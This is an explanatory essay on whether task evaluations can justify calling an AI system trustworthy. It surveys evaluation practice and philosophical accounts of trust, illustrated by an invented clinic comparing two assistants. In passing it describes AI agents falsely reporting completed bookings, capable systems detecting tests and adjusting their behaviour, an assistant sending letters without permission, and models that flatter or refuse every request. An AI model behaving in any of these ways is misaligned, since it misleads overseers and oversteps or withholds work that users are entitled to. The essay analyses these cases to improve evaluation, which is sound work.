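# Can Many Task Evaluations Show That an AI System Is Trustworthy?

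## From task results to a verdict of trustworthiness

Developers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems with task evaluations, each of which scores a system on one kind of task under stated conditions. For example, a language model might answer a few hundred chemistry questions, or a customer-service agent might process a batch of simulated refunds. People deciding whether to buy, license or use a system often want to know, more broadly, whether they can trust it. "This system is trustworthy" is a general claim because it isn't limited to a particular task. Philosophers of trust, statisticians and safety engineers disagree about whether many task evaluations can justify such a claim, and about which tasks the evaluations would have to cover.

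### What a score says

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses vocabulary typical of current practice. An evaluator writes test items, each with defined inputs and success criteria. Anthropic calls an item a "task", but here a task is a kind of work, such as processing refunds. Each attempt at an item is a trial. A grader scores the attempt, and may be a program that runs checks, another model working from a rubric, or a human expert. A careful grader checks the outcome, meaning the actual state of things when the trial ends, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

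The same system may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators run several trials and report a rate. Which rate they should report depends on how the system will be used. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its trials and the trials are independent, its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, which may be the figure that matters to a programmer who can throw away failed attempts. A customer who expects the same service every time should care about the agent's chance of succeeding all three times, which is 0.75³, or about 42%.

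A score also depends on someone's definition of success. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution. Anthropic considers this a creative success that the test missed, but an airline might disagree.

*New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two ways to read even a sound score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions that the test samples. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population. Averages can also hide the pattern of errors.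 The models that NIST examined averaged roughly 83% on two sets of problems, one about simple tables of data and one about the validity of arguments. On the table problems, their results varied less between runs of the same question, but more from one question to another, than they did on the arguments.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that does no better overall than a coin toss but is right more often about some kinds of case than about others, as a credit-scoring model might be for certain groups of applicants. A loan officer who knows which groups these are has some basis for trusting the model on them. On this account, trust that a model is correct depends on knowing where it goes right and wrong, which an average doesn't show.

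### Why people want a general claim as well

Although scores are closely tied to tasks and conditions, people draw broader conclusions from them for two reasons.

One source of demand for a verdict is commercial and regulatory. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that buyers, regulators and investors lack a comparable signal of which systems deserve trust. They apply the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a firm that spends heavily on safety earns nothing extra for it. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. People in that position want a verdict and are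 unlikely to work through forty separate test results.

The other reason is that the systems have changed. Older language software did one job, such as labelling film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and a test of that job covered most of what a user needed to know. *Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023), a position paper on language models, describes how this stopped being true once users began to set tasks in their own words. Since then, developers have given models tools and let them carry out long sequences of actions. An office that gives an AI agent access to its mail, calendar and files cannot list in advance everything its staff will ask for. It has to rely on some expectation of how the agent will handle unlisted tasks, and a general claim of trustworthiness would supply one.

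Demand for a general claim is not evidence that anyone can support it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, observe that evaluators of AI agents use isolated tests and often invoke "trustworthiness" without defining it measurably. Evaluators need to define the term carefully before any evidence can count for or against a system's trustworthiness.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

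Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform. People who rely on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it fails, but it has not betrayed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses this contrast to distinguish reliance from trust, which can be betrayed. Most philosophers take trust to be reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, but disagree about the factor. Annette Baier says it is the expectation that the other person will act out of goodwill, while Hawley says it is a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who regularly eats the leftovers relies on the colleague without trusting him, since he has promised nothing. But if the two have agreed to share his lunch and he brings none, the other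 person has grounds for complaint.

It is not obvious that an AI system can have goodwill or make a commitment. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that some philosophers for this reason call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense" and would speak only of reliance. It also cites a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but unnatural to say "I trust the moon", so ordinary speakers seem not to share this objection. Even if the sceptics are right, evaluators would still have to use scores on particular tasks to support a weaker general claim, "this system is reliable", with no task specified.

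Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted, and either can occur without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust unwarranted when, for example, a user trusts a model's predictions because its interface looks expensive. She may be right, since a large budget may have paid for both a good interface and a good model, but making the model worse would not change her trust. A survey showing that many customers trust a product is evidence about their trust, so it cannot replace task evaluations, which are evidence about the product's trustworthiness.

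Trustworthiness also covers more than skill, since a highly capable system may be deceptive. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust that a system will get the job done (performance trust) from trust that it is ethical and sincere (moral trust).

Trust comes in three grammatical forms, and the differences among them run through the whole debate:

- Three-place trust has the form "A trusts B to do X". You trust your neighbour to water the plants while you are away, but perhaps not to look after your daughter.
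- Two-place trust has the form "A trusts B". You trust your sister, and have no particular errand in mind.
- One-place trust has the form "A is trusting". A traveller who takes it for granted that strangers on a night train will leave her in peace is trusting, whoever the strangers are.

Philosophers dispute which form is basic, and most choose the three-place one. Two-place trust does not mean trusting someone to do everything. As Faulkner (2015) points out in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, there is always a limit to what we will trust another person to do. A person can, for example, trust her sister completely without letting her fly a plane.

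Statements about trustworthiness have a similar form. *U-Trustworthy Models* (2024) evaluates claims of the form "B is trustworthy to do X". In that paper, B stands for a predictive model and X for a set of decision tasks. The general claim, "B is trustworthy", leaves out X. One-place trust describes the person who trusts, so testing an AI system does not provide direct evidence about it.

### The inference and its three gaps

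With these terms in place, the inference at issue looks like this:

- Premise 1: the system scored s₁ on task 1, under the conditions of test 1.
- Premise 2: the system scored s₂ on task 2, under the conditions of test 2.
- And so on, to premise n: the system scored sₙ on task n, under the conditions of test n.
- Conclusion: the system is trustworthy.

The premises can all be true and the conclusion false. There are three places where this can happen.

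The first gap is between the results on the tested tasks and a single verdict. The evaluator has n scores and must reach a conclusion that is not a number, so she needs a rule or argument for aggregating the scores into a verdict. She might average the scores, require a minimum on each, or give some tasks more weight. The scores do not determine which of these she should choose, and more testing would not either, since two evaluators who knew every score exactly could still disagree about the verdict.

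The second gap is between tested and untested tasks. *Establishing Trustworthiness* argues that a benchmark result can support trust in a model on the tasks the benchmark covers, but is insufficient for tasks outside it, where much real use takes place. Similarly, in robotics, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated perception model does not establish that the robot will intervene in time.

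The third gap is between test and use, and it can exist even for a task that the evaluator has tested thoroughly. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on a model's observed behaviour as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. This trust assumes that the test data represent the cases the user will meet, that those cases do not change much over time, and that a good score implies the behaviour the user is counting on. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that the most capable systems are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it. They also distinguish outputs, such as a score or a refusal rate, from outcomes, which are the effects on people once an organisation uses the system.

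An evaluator can close one gap and leave the others open. Suppose a firm recorded and graded everything its AI agent did for a year. The gap between test and use would nearly vanish for that year. But the firm would still have to decide how to weigh a hundred late replies against one leaked file, and it would have little evidence of how well the agent would do a new kind of work.

One could avoid much of this by claiming less. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires a credible claim to specify the system's configuration, the mix of tasks, the environment, the evaluation conditions and the assumptions under which the claim holds. Such a claim is far easier to support, but it is no longer the general claim that the buyer or regulator wanted.

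### Two assistants in a clinic

In this invented example, a clinic is choosing between two AI assistants and has tested both on six tasks. Each score is the share of trials the assistant passed.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising notes | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Drafting letters | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Scheduling | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Looking up doses | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Confidentiality | 0.98 | 0.94 |
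| Staying within authorised actions | 0.80 | 0.94 |

System A is ahead on five tasks and well behind on the sixth. In one trial in five it did something it had no permission to do, such as sending a letter a doctor had asked it only to draft. This combination is plausible. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who use a general-purpose agent, treats the quality of an agent's output and whether it stays within its authority as separate matters, so an agent may do well on one and badly on the other. Qi and colleagues list unauthorised actions among the failures with serious consequences in deployment.

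System B is not necessarily the safe choice. It failed the dose look-up in 6 trials out of 100, compared with 3 for A, and it failed on confidentiality three times as often as A. A doctor who reads every letter before it goes out might reasonably prefer A, but a clinic that plans to let the assistant work unsupervised overnight might not. All three gaps are also present here. The clinic has no agreed way to turn six numbers into a verdict; its staff will soon ask for tasks the table doesn't cover, such as replying to a complaint; and the test notes may have been tidier than the ones doctors dictate at the end of a shift.

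Which assistant, if either, is trustworthy depends on how one interprets the general claim, and there are five main views. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, hold that a system is trustworthy when it does well enough on every task that matters in the context. Others hold that trustworthiness is always relative to a task and a user. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) fits this view, since it describes trust as a judgement that depends on context. Faulkner and a minority of philosophers regard trust in an agent as a distinct attitude that cannot be produced by adding up trust on separate tasks. On a statistical view, the general claim is about average conduct over the deployment distribution, which is the mix of situations a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Specialists in safety assurance ask for an explicit argument that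 connects the evidence to the overall claim, and do not accept a score as a substitute.

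## The view that a system must do well enough on every task that matters

Policy documents usually explain trustworthy AI with a list. The one from the European Commission's expert group has seven items, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability, and many companies have published their own. Simion and Kelp complain that such lists come with no reasons for including the items on them. If someone proposes to add transparency or remove explainability, we can't tell from the list whether they are right. A list that fits every familiar system may also fail on an unusual one. Purves, Sturm and Madock similarly complain that the people who draw up the criteria have not explained why a system that meets them deserves trust.

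Simion and Kelp look for a single property that would determine the right list for each kind of system. They propose a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, and a system can have one even if the occasion has not arisen yet. This proposal gives the general claim a fairly exact meaning.

### From one task to the general claim

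The two philosophers first worked the account out for people. Kelp and Simion (2023), in *What is trustworthiness?*, analysed both "Ann is trustworthy when it comes to keeping your secrets" and plain "Ann is trustworthy" in terms of this disposition. The definitions start with a single task and build up to the general claim:

- S is maximally trustworthy to do X if and only if S has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil its obligations to do X.
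- S's degree of trustworthiness to do X depends on how near S comes to that maximum.
- "S is trustworthy" is true in a context if and only if S comes near enough to the maximum on every relevant task to surpass a threshold that the context sets.

*Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* (Simion and Willard-Kyle, 2023) defines the strength of a disposition as the probability that an agent acts as it should, given that it has the obligation and conditions are suitable. For example, suppose George usually washes the dishes when it is his turn, but not during the Eurovision final or when he is about to finish a book. Ann also skips them for Eurovision, but never for a book. She is therefore more trustworthy than George at washing dishes, though neither is maximally trustworthy.

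On this reading of strength, let p(S, X) be the probability that S does X when it has an obligation to do X and conditions are suitable. Let R be the set of relevant tasks, and d the threshold. The general claim "S is trustworthy" is then true when p(S, X) > d for every X in R. Under this rule, unlike an average, a very high value on one task cannot make up for a low value on another.

Reliable behaviour counts only where there is an obligation, so an AI system's high scores on tasks it has no obligation to perform do not support the general claim that it is trustworthy.

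The disposition also has to belong to S. Simion and Willard-Kyle describe a dog owner who leaves her dog with George. The dog comes to no harm, but only because George's parents go to great lengths to make sure he looks after it. An AI agent that never sends an unapproved letter because the mail server blocks every attempt is in George's position. The agent and the server together may deserve trust, but testing them together doesn't show that the agent would refrain from sending unapproved letters without the server. An evaluator who applies the definition therefore has to say what counts as part of the system.

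### Breadth first, then depth

The definition leaves breadth and depth to be set by context. Breadth is the set of tasks on which a system must do well for the general claim to be true, and depth is how strongly it must be disposed to do well on each of them. Simion and Kelp have context set breadth first, because we can't say how strong a disposition must be until we know what it is a disposition to do.

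How context determines the range of tasks that matter depends on the form of the claim. "Ann is a trustworthy physician" names a domain, which supplies a first list of tasks, such as diagnosing illness and prescribing medication. The practical interests of the people making the claim then affect which of those tasks count, so Ann's patients and the hospital's stakeholders may end up with different lists. Philosophers call this kind of claim attributive, and "this is a trustworthy tumour detector" is another example. They call "Ann is trustworthy" predicative. It names no domain, so only the speakers' practical interests determine which tasks count. The general claim that buyers and regulators want from AI evaluators, "this system is trustworthy", is also predicative, so it gives less indication of which tasks the system must do well.

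The required depth varies with what is at stake. Simion and Willard-Kyle compare Ann and George as restaurant dishwashers with Ann and George as teenagers washing dishes at home. The same dishwashing record might be good enough at home but not in the restaurant. The required depth can also differ between tasks in the same context, so a clinic could demand more of an assistant when it looks up doses than when it drafts letters.

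Simion and Kelp want to allow for more than one way to be trustworthy, so a context may supply several sets of tasks. The claim is then true if S does well enough on every task in at least one of the sets. Suppose patients write to a clinic with questions about their medication. One assistant might answer these questions correctly, and another might recognise them and pass them to a pharmacist. The clinic could accept either assistant, but not one that did only half of each job.

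Breadth comes before depth because the relevant tasks give a claim of trustworthiness its meaning. Choosing them first is also good practice for evaluators, since someone who picks them after seeing the scores can make almost any system pass.

### How software comes to have obligations

Simion and Kelp derive a piece of software's obligations from its functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it ought to beat. We can say that a heart that beats too slowly is malfunctioning without crediting it with a mind or a will. They see this as an advantage of their account over those that require goodwill or good character, because people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without first settling whether it means well.

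Artefacts get functions in two ways. A design function comes from the designer's intentions, and an artefact can have one without ever fulfilling it, as failed inventions do. An etiological function comes from a history of success. Earlier knives cut things, which benefited their users, and that benefit partly explains why there are still knives. Cutting is therefore the etiological function of knives, whatever any particular cutler intended.

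A system's design function and its etiological function usually agree. As an example of a conflict, Simion and Kelp describe a cancer-diagnosis system that cannot recognise the simplest, most common tumours because of a design flaw. The system works exactly as designed, so it fulfils its design function. But such systems continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so by the standard of its etiological function it is malfunctioning. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function overrides the design function, and that the system is therefore less trustworthy than an ordinary one that finds such tumours.

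They justify the override by claiming that, for anything with a function, reliable success at that function comes first. They add that when people discover a more reliable way for an artefact to do its job, later designs tend to adopt it. This second claim is a generalisation about the history of engineering, and it explains why the two functions tend to converge. It does not show that a system built before they converge already breaches an obligation, so the justification depends mostly on the first claim.

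The account does give the reasons that the published lists lacked. Explainability belongs on the list for a system that scores creditworthiness, because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know why in order to do better next time. Simion and Kelp think it matters much less for a diagnostic system, since most patients would understand little however much was explained to them. The account also means that an evaluator cannot simply take her list of tasks from the developer's specification, which may leave out what systems of that kind are for.

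### The verdict on the clinic's two assistants

The rule gives definite answers for the clinic's choice between System A, which scored 0.80 on staying within authorised actions and at least 0.97 on everything else, and System B, which scored 0.94 on every task. Suppose for now that these scores equal the strengths of the dispositions, that all six tasks are relevant, and that the clinic sets depth at 0.90. B passes. A fails because its 0.80 is below 0.90, and its near-perfect scheduling cannot make up for that.

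Now suppose that a doctor reads every letter and approves every action before it takes effect. The clinic might then reasonably leave staying within authorised actions out of the relevant set, because the doctor's check covers it. Both A and B pass on the remaining five tasks. Raising the depth to 0.95 changes the result again.

| Relevant tasks | Depth | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.90 | Fails | Passes |
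| All except authorised actions | 0.90 | Passes | Passes |
| All six | 0.95 | Fails | Fails |
| All except authorised actions | 0.95 | Passes | Fails |

Under this account, the same twelve scores can make either A or B the only trustworthy assistant. The clinic's needs differ between the four cases, so this is not necessarily a defect. But it gives a lot of responsibility to whoever chooses the tasks and the threshold.

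Scores are also only estimates of dispositions. If each score comes from 100 independent trials, a score of 0.94 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.87 and 0.97. B's true rate may therefore be below 0.90 on one or more tasks even though all its scores are above 0.90, and this is more likely with six tasks than with one.

The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the work into tasks. Suppose 2% of the clinic's letters go to patients who need them in another language, and A gets all of these wrong and every other letter right. If drafting letters counts as a single task, A still scores 0.98 on it. If the evaluator lists the translated letters separately, A scores zero on a relevant task and is not trustworthy. Simion and Kelp give no rule for how finely to divide the work, and when a system must do well on every task, a finer division can make this standard harder to meet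 but never easier.

### Commitments as another way to draw up the list

Katherine Hawley's account would produce the list differently. Commitment is central to it, according to Lewendon-Evans's *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of her 2019 book of the same name. On Hawley's view, to be trustworthy is to avoid unfulfilled commitments. This requires caution about making new commitments and diligence in fulfilling existing ones, so a trustworthy person does not commit to more than she is competent to do. Her motives do not matter, which is why Kelsall (2022) classes the account as non-motivational.

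This view appeals to someone testing an AI system because they could look up the relevant tasks, which would be the ones the system has, in some sense, committed to performing. Software does not literally commit itself to anything, but Simion and Kelp consider a version of the view on which a system's commitments come from its design. A cancer-diagnosis system would be committed to finding tumours because its designers built it to find them.

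They object that this version doesn't penalise bad design enough. The system whose design leaves out common tumours fulfils all its commitments, so it would count as just as trustworthy as a system that finds them. Worse, a system designed to crash whenever it met a common tumour would keep its commitments each time it crashed. For people, Hawley's answer is that we take on some commitments indirectly, by entering a role or a relationship. The corresponding answer for AI would be that any cancer-diagnosis system is committed to finding common tumours, however it is designed. But that commitment would have to come from a design for cancer-diagnosis systems in general, and no such design exists, because only particular products and models have designs.

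A defender of Hawley could reply that the vendor makes the commitment. A company that sells a system as a cancer detector has told its customers what the system will do, and they can hold the company to that. This seems right, and it deals with the missing tumours, but the trustworthiness in question is then the company's rather than the system's.

Simion and Kelp's last objection concerns the negative form of Hawley's account. A self-driving car that refuses to go to City Hall, or anywhere else, has no unfulfilled commitments, so Hawley's account counts it as trustworthy. Simion and Kelp find it less trustworthy than a car that accepts the instruction and sometimes fails. Similarly, a language model that declined every request would score very well on avoiding bad conduct. Only a test of whether it does its work would reveal the problem, and a function-based list must include such a test.

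### Four critics and the replies

The *Asian Journal of Philosophy* published four commentaries on the account, to which Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, replied.

Fei Song denies that current AI systems can be trustworthy. She holds that trustworthiness requires goodwill. She also holds that anything we can trust could betray us, and she thinks it an unwelcome result that an AI system could do that. On her view, the network to which the system belongs can be trustworthy, provided that the members capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the others are reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that a failure can be a betrayal, and not merely a disappointment, when we were entitled to expect better. They argue that an AI system's functions set norms that give us this entitlement, so it may not be absurd to speak of betrayal. They add that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-kept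 car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. Against the network proposal, they point out that an institution can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine works.

This dispute has a limited effect on evaluators' work, because they need a list of relevant tasks whether they call the result trustworthiness or reliability. But under Song's proposal, they would have to test the doctors who approve the clinic's letters as well as the assistant that drafts them. *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) later reworked the network account with lexical thresholds, which are usually minimums that take priority over gains elsewhere. This approach may therefore have something in common with Simion and Kelp's rule.

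Choi raises two problems in *The Trustworthiness of AI*. The first concerns doing more than one is obliged to do. Suppose that one device has an obligation to navigate vehicles and another navigates them equally well without any obligation. Choi thinks that the second is at least as trustworthy as the first, and arguably more so, whereas on Simion and Kelp's account its navigating does not count toward its trustworthiness. Kelp and Simion reply that, on the most common philosophical view of such cases, there is an obligation, but one that nobody may enforce or that the agent has an excuse for not meeting. Where there is no obligation, they doubt that doing more increases trustworthiness. Suppose that two nurseries have identical records, but one gives the children a sticker every Friday. Parents may prefer that nursery, but they have no reason to trust it more. The example is persuasive for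 trivial extras, but Choi has in mind extras that matter to people in need.

I think Choi's other problem is more serious for the theory. Suppose a bioengineer created a woman with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and she has survived because she is good at it. Navigating is then both her design function and the reason she still exists, yet she surely has no obligation to spend her life doing it, and it is unclear why a navigation system should have one. Kelp and Simion answer that functions do not create unconditional obligations. A GPS unit that nobody ever installs in a car breaks no norm by failing to guide anyone, because the norm is only that it should guide people when it is working normally in normal conditions. This clarifies the norm but does not explain why the woman, who is working normally in normal conditions, is free to stop.

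Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, advises critics to concede the point anyway, since they would otherwise have to deny either that AI systems have functions or that functions generate norms. A modest version of the idea may be enough for testing. "This detector ought to find tumours" doesn't have to mean more than that the detector is defective if it doesn't find them, and a list of possible defects can serve as a list of things to test.

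Carter's own objection is that some systems have bad functions. YouTube's recommender keeps people watching, which brings in advertising revenue, and researchers have found that it recommends conspiracy videos out of proportion to what viewers search for. If keeping people watching is its function, it becomes more trustworthy as it gets better at doing so, and Carter finds that result unacceptable. Simion and Kelp could avoid it by counting only representational functions, which involve getting something right about the world, as tumour detectors and face-recognition systems do. But then AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer programs, could not qualify either, because its function is to produce useful code.

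Kelp and Simion accept the first result. They reply that the recommender may be maximally trustworthy *at keeping people watching*, but is not trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not its function. It can be a trustworthy recommender without being good, since being good of a kind does not require being good. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who promptly carries out the killing his boss has ordered.

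The reply is consistent, but it supports only the attributive claim, and the recommender's viewers may want to know whether the system is trustworthy without qualification. On the 2023 definitions, their interests help to determine the relevant tasks, and one of those tasks could well be to avoid misleading them. It is unclear what follows if the recommender has no obligation to perform that task. If having no obligation counts as failing, the viewers are right to call the system untrustworthy, but if it counts as having nothing to violate, the system passes by default. Kelp and Simion's reply fits the first reading, whereas Simion and Willard-Kyle's remark that without an obligation nobody is "non-trivially" trustworthy leaves room for the second. The first reading is safer for evaluators, because on the second a developer could shorten the list of tests just by giving its system a narrower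 function. But on the first reading, the relevant tasks depend mostly on the interests of the people making the claim and rather little on the system's function.

Rune Nyrup shares Carter's worry but proposes a different source of obligations. On his view, an AI system takes on a role in a social practice, such as medical diagnosis, and its obligations come from the norms that should govern that role. Kelp and Simion doubt that this helps, because a recommender's social function may just be to recommend watchable videos, and it may do that perfectly. They also don't think moral norms apply to a machine just because it has taken over a human role, since factory machines did that long ago without becoming subject to moral norms. In their view, moral norms govern us, so if a recommender spreads conspiracy theories, we have a reason to modify it, use it cautiously or not use it at all, but this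 doesn't affect how trustworthy it is.

On Kelp and Simion's account, a system can be trustworthy without being fit to use. This is a serious drawback if a general claim of trustworthiness is meant to help people decide what to buy or license. A regulator who learned that a system was trustworthy in this sense would still have to ask whether anyone should use it.

### What is a general-purpose model for?

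A tumour detector has one job, which determines most of the tasks that matter, but a general-purpose language model has no comparable job. Writing in early 2023, Carter took ChatGPT to be optimised for conversational fluency, even over accuracy when the two conflict. On that description, the model's function doesn't require accuracy, even though many people were already using it to look up facts.

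If the function of such a model were instead to do whatever its users ask, the relevant tasks would include everything that anyone might ask for, some of it impossible and some harmful. No system could do well enough on all of these tasks, so none would be trustworthy.

Another option is to look at why models of this kind persist, but here the override rule can go wrong. In the tumour case, the etiological function requires more than the faulty design. Suppose, however, that a developer intends its chatbot to be accurate, while chatbots persist largely because people enjoy talking to something that agrees with them. Where accuracy and agreement conflict, the etiological function would override the developer's intention, and the chatbot would have an obligation to flatter. Simion and Kelp could answer that accuracy also helps explain why chatbots persist, since few people would keep paying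 for one that was usually wrong. That is probably true, but the model's obligations would then depend on facts about customers' motives that no evaluator can establish. They also could not easily claim that flattery benefits nobody, since they accept that keeping people watching is a function of YouTube's recommender.

The most promising answer is to define a system's function by its use. Once a clinic installs a general-purpose model to handle its correspondence and appointments, the model is a clinic assistant, and "trustworthy clinic assistant" is an attributive claim limited to that domain. But AI clinic assistants have a short history, so much of the list would have to come from design, including the clinic's own instructions. If the clinic forgot to say that the assistant must not send letters without approval, the problem of bad design would return. The natural remedy is to ask what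 we expect of a human clerk in the same job, but that is close to Nyrup's proposal, which Kelp and Simion reject.

Even a good initial list of tasks would go out of date. Choi imagines a general AI system that acquires new functions by interacting with its surroundings. Choi stipulates that these are neither design functions nor etiological ones, so on Simion and Kelp's account they create no obligations. In the clinic, replying to complaints could be a less futuristic example. Once the staff depended on the assistant for this, they would naturally count it among the tasks that matter, though nobody designed the assistant to do it.

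On this view, the general claim that a system is trustworthy covers every relevant task, so one clear failure is enough to refute it. To confirm it, an evaluator needs good results on all of those tasks and grounds for thinking that her list of them is complete.

Simion and Kelp hold that which tasks are relevant depends on the context of each claim, largely on the interests of the people making it. A clinic's manager who says that the assistant is trustworthy and a patient who says that it is not may both be correct, because the patient cares about confidentiality more than the manager does. This does little harm in conversation, where people can ask each other what they mean. But a regulator issues a certificate in one context and buyers read it in many others, each with its own relevant tasks and its own threshold. The regulator could prevent misunderstanding by printing the tasks and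 the threshold on the certificate, but it would then be certifying the system for those tasks only.

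## The view that trustworthiness is always relative to a task and a user

If buyers can't read a certificate correctly unless it lists its tasks and its threshold, perhaps the general claim that a system is trustworthy is incomplete. Relativists think this claim has no definite meaning until someone adds for whom and for what, just as "this key fits" has none until someone names a lock. Simion and Kelp let the context of a conversation supply the tasks, and the general claim can then be true. For a relativist, the only true claims are about particular users and particular kinds of work, and collecting many of them doesn't establish a general one.

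### Why the claim needs a user and a task

The political scientist Russell Hardin held that one person trusts another with regard to a particular matter. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the central passage of his book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which says that you trust someone who wants your relationship to continue and so has his own reasons to take your interests in that matter seriously. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. For example, a fishmonger wants his regular customer to come back, so he has a reason to sell her fresh fish. He has no such reason to keep quiet about her divorce, or to sell fresh fish to a tourist who is leaving in the morning.

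The two customers also know different things about him. Hardin argues in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that people have to decide whom to trust based on what they know, so the tourist may have no grounds for trust even when the fish is fresh.

The philosopher Karen Jones also thinks that trustworthiness is relative to a person and a matter, but she rejects Hardin's explanation. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of her 2012 paper, she discusses his example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer use army funds for their joint profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Until then he had behaved just as a trustworthy partner would, so a record of his conduct would have been excellent. Jones concludes that he was acting for his own advantage all along and never responded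 to the officer's dependence on him.

She builds that response into her definition. B is trustworthy with respect to A in domain D if and only if:

- B is competent in D; and
- if A were counting on B in D, B would treat this as a compelling reason to do what A was counting on.

Jones holds that you count on someone when your plans depend on an expectation, so that you end up worse off if it proves false. A compelling reason can be outweighed, but not easily.

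The domain has to stay in the definition because people have what Jones calls a "patchwork of competences". A kind and conscientious dentist may be very bad at accounting, and that is not a defect in his character. Honesty is different because the social skill needed to be honest without being rude is part of honesty. Jones infers that there can be no generalised disposition to be trustworthy, at least as long as trustworthiness is relative to a person and a domain.

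She argues for keeping trustworthiness relative to a user with the example of a spy among the commanders of a genocidal enemy. The commanders and the liberation army both count on him, and he can be trustworthy to the army only by letting the commanders down. Honesty never requires a lie, though justice may, but trustworthiness towards one person can require betraying another. More skill would not remove the conflict. An AI agent that negotiates rents for a landlord could face a similar conflict when a prospective tenant asks it whether the rent is fair.

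Jones's definition does not apply to AI without changes. She introduces trust and trustworthiness as concepts for creatures who can recognise that others depend on them, and uses reliability for everything else. She also rejects accounts that define trustworthiness as a high enough probability of doing the task, because they do not distinguish between acting from fear, habit and goodwill. Task evaluations mostly measure that probability. An evaluator could still keep the structure of the definition and test a behavioural counterpart of its second condition, namely whether the system keeps doing what a user depends on when another instruction or goal competes with it.

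In *Trust within Limits* (2018), Jason D'Cruz argues that the basic notion of trust is "X trusts Y in domain D". He rejects both the usual view, that the basic notion is trusting someone to do a specific thing, and Domenicucci and Holton's view that it is trust between two people, with no domain specified. He thinks only the domain-based notion explains how trust relates to goodwill and to distrust, and why wise people trust so selectively. In *Trust and Distrust* (2020), D'Cruz gives an example of why single tasks are too narrow. A patient may distrust her doctor because he seems inattentive or too fond of the drug companies' favours, without expecting him to fail at anything in particular.

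This is plausible, but it raises a problem for relativists. A domain such as clinical correspondence includes many letters that no test has covered. A claim about the whole domain therefore goes beyond its evidence, as the general claim does, though not as far.

### Can a system be trustworthy by itself?

Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022), in *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, set out the relativist case to answer it. They are concerned with national identification systems, which must serve all of a country's citizens, including those whose interests conflict. Their clearest example is a military drone that belongs to the blue side in a war. Blue soldiers can trust it and red soldiers cannot, and part of what makes it trustworthy to blue is that it acts against red. If trustworthiness were a property of the drone alone, it should be the same for both sides.

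Their answer starts from promises. Someone who makes few promises and keeps them all is a good promisor, even to people she has promised nothing. Likewise, the drone has given red soldiers no reason to expect its help, so it doesn't betray their trust when it attacks them. The same reasoning applies to limits of skill. A man may say that he trusts his wife to edit a paper but not to fly a plane. But if he asked her to fly one, she would refuse, and Smart and his co-authors count her refusal as evidence of her trustworthiness.

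They conclude that being trustworthy means being disposed to minimise errors in what people expect when they depend on you. An agent can do this by meeting an expectation or by correcting it. An agent that gives equal weight to all such errors, whoever holds the expectation, is trustworthy without qualification.

This proposal shows that a claim of trustworthiness can make sense without naming a user or task, but it may not be the claim buyers want. Red soldiers who learned that the drone was trustworthy in this sense still couldn't rely on it for anything. An assistant that refused every request, and said in advance that it would, would qualify because it would create no false expectations, just as Simion and Kelp's car that refuses to go anywhere qualifies on Hawley's account. The proposal also works best for people who deal with the system directly. A patient whose letter is drafted by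 a clinic's assistant may not know that the assistant exists, so it can't correct her expectations. Jones allows for this kind of dependence, where people have no choice but to count on something.

### Benchmarks said to measure general ability

AI researchers arrived at a similar dispute in a different way. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised test sets that researchers treated as measures of general vision or general language understanding. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

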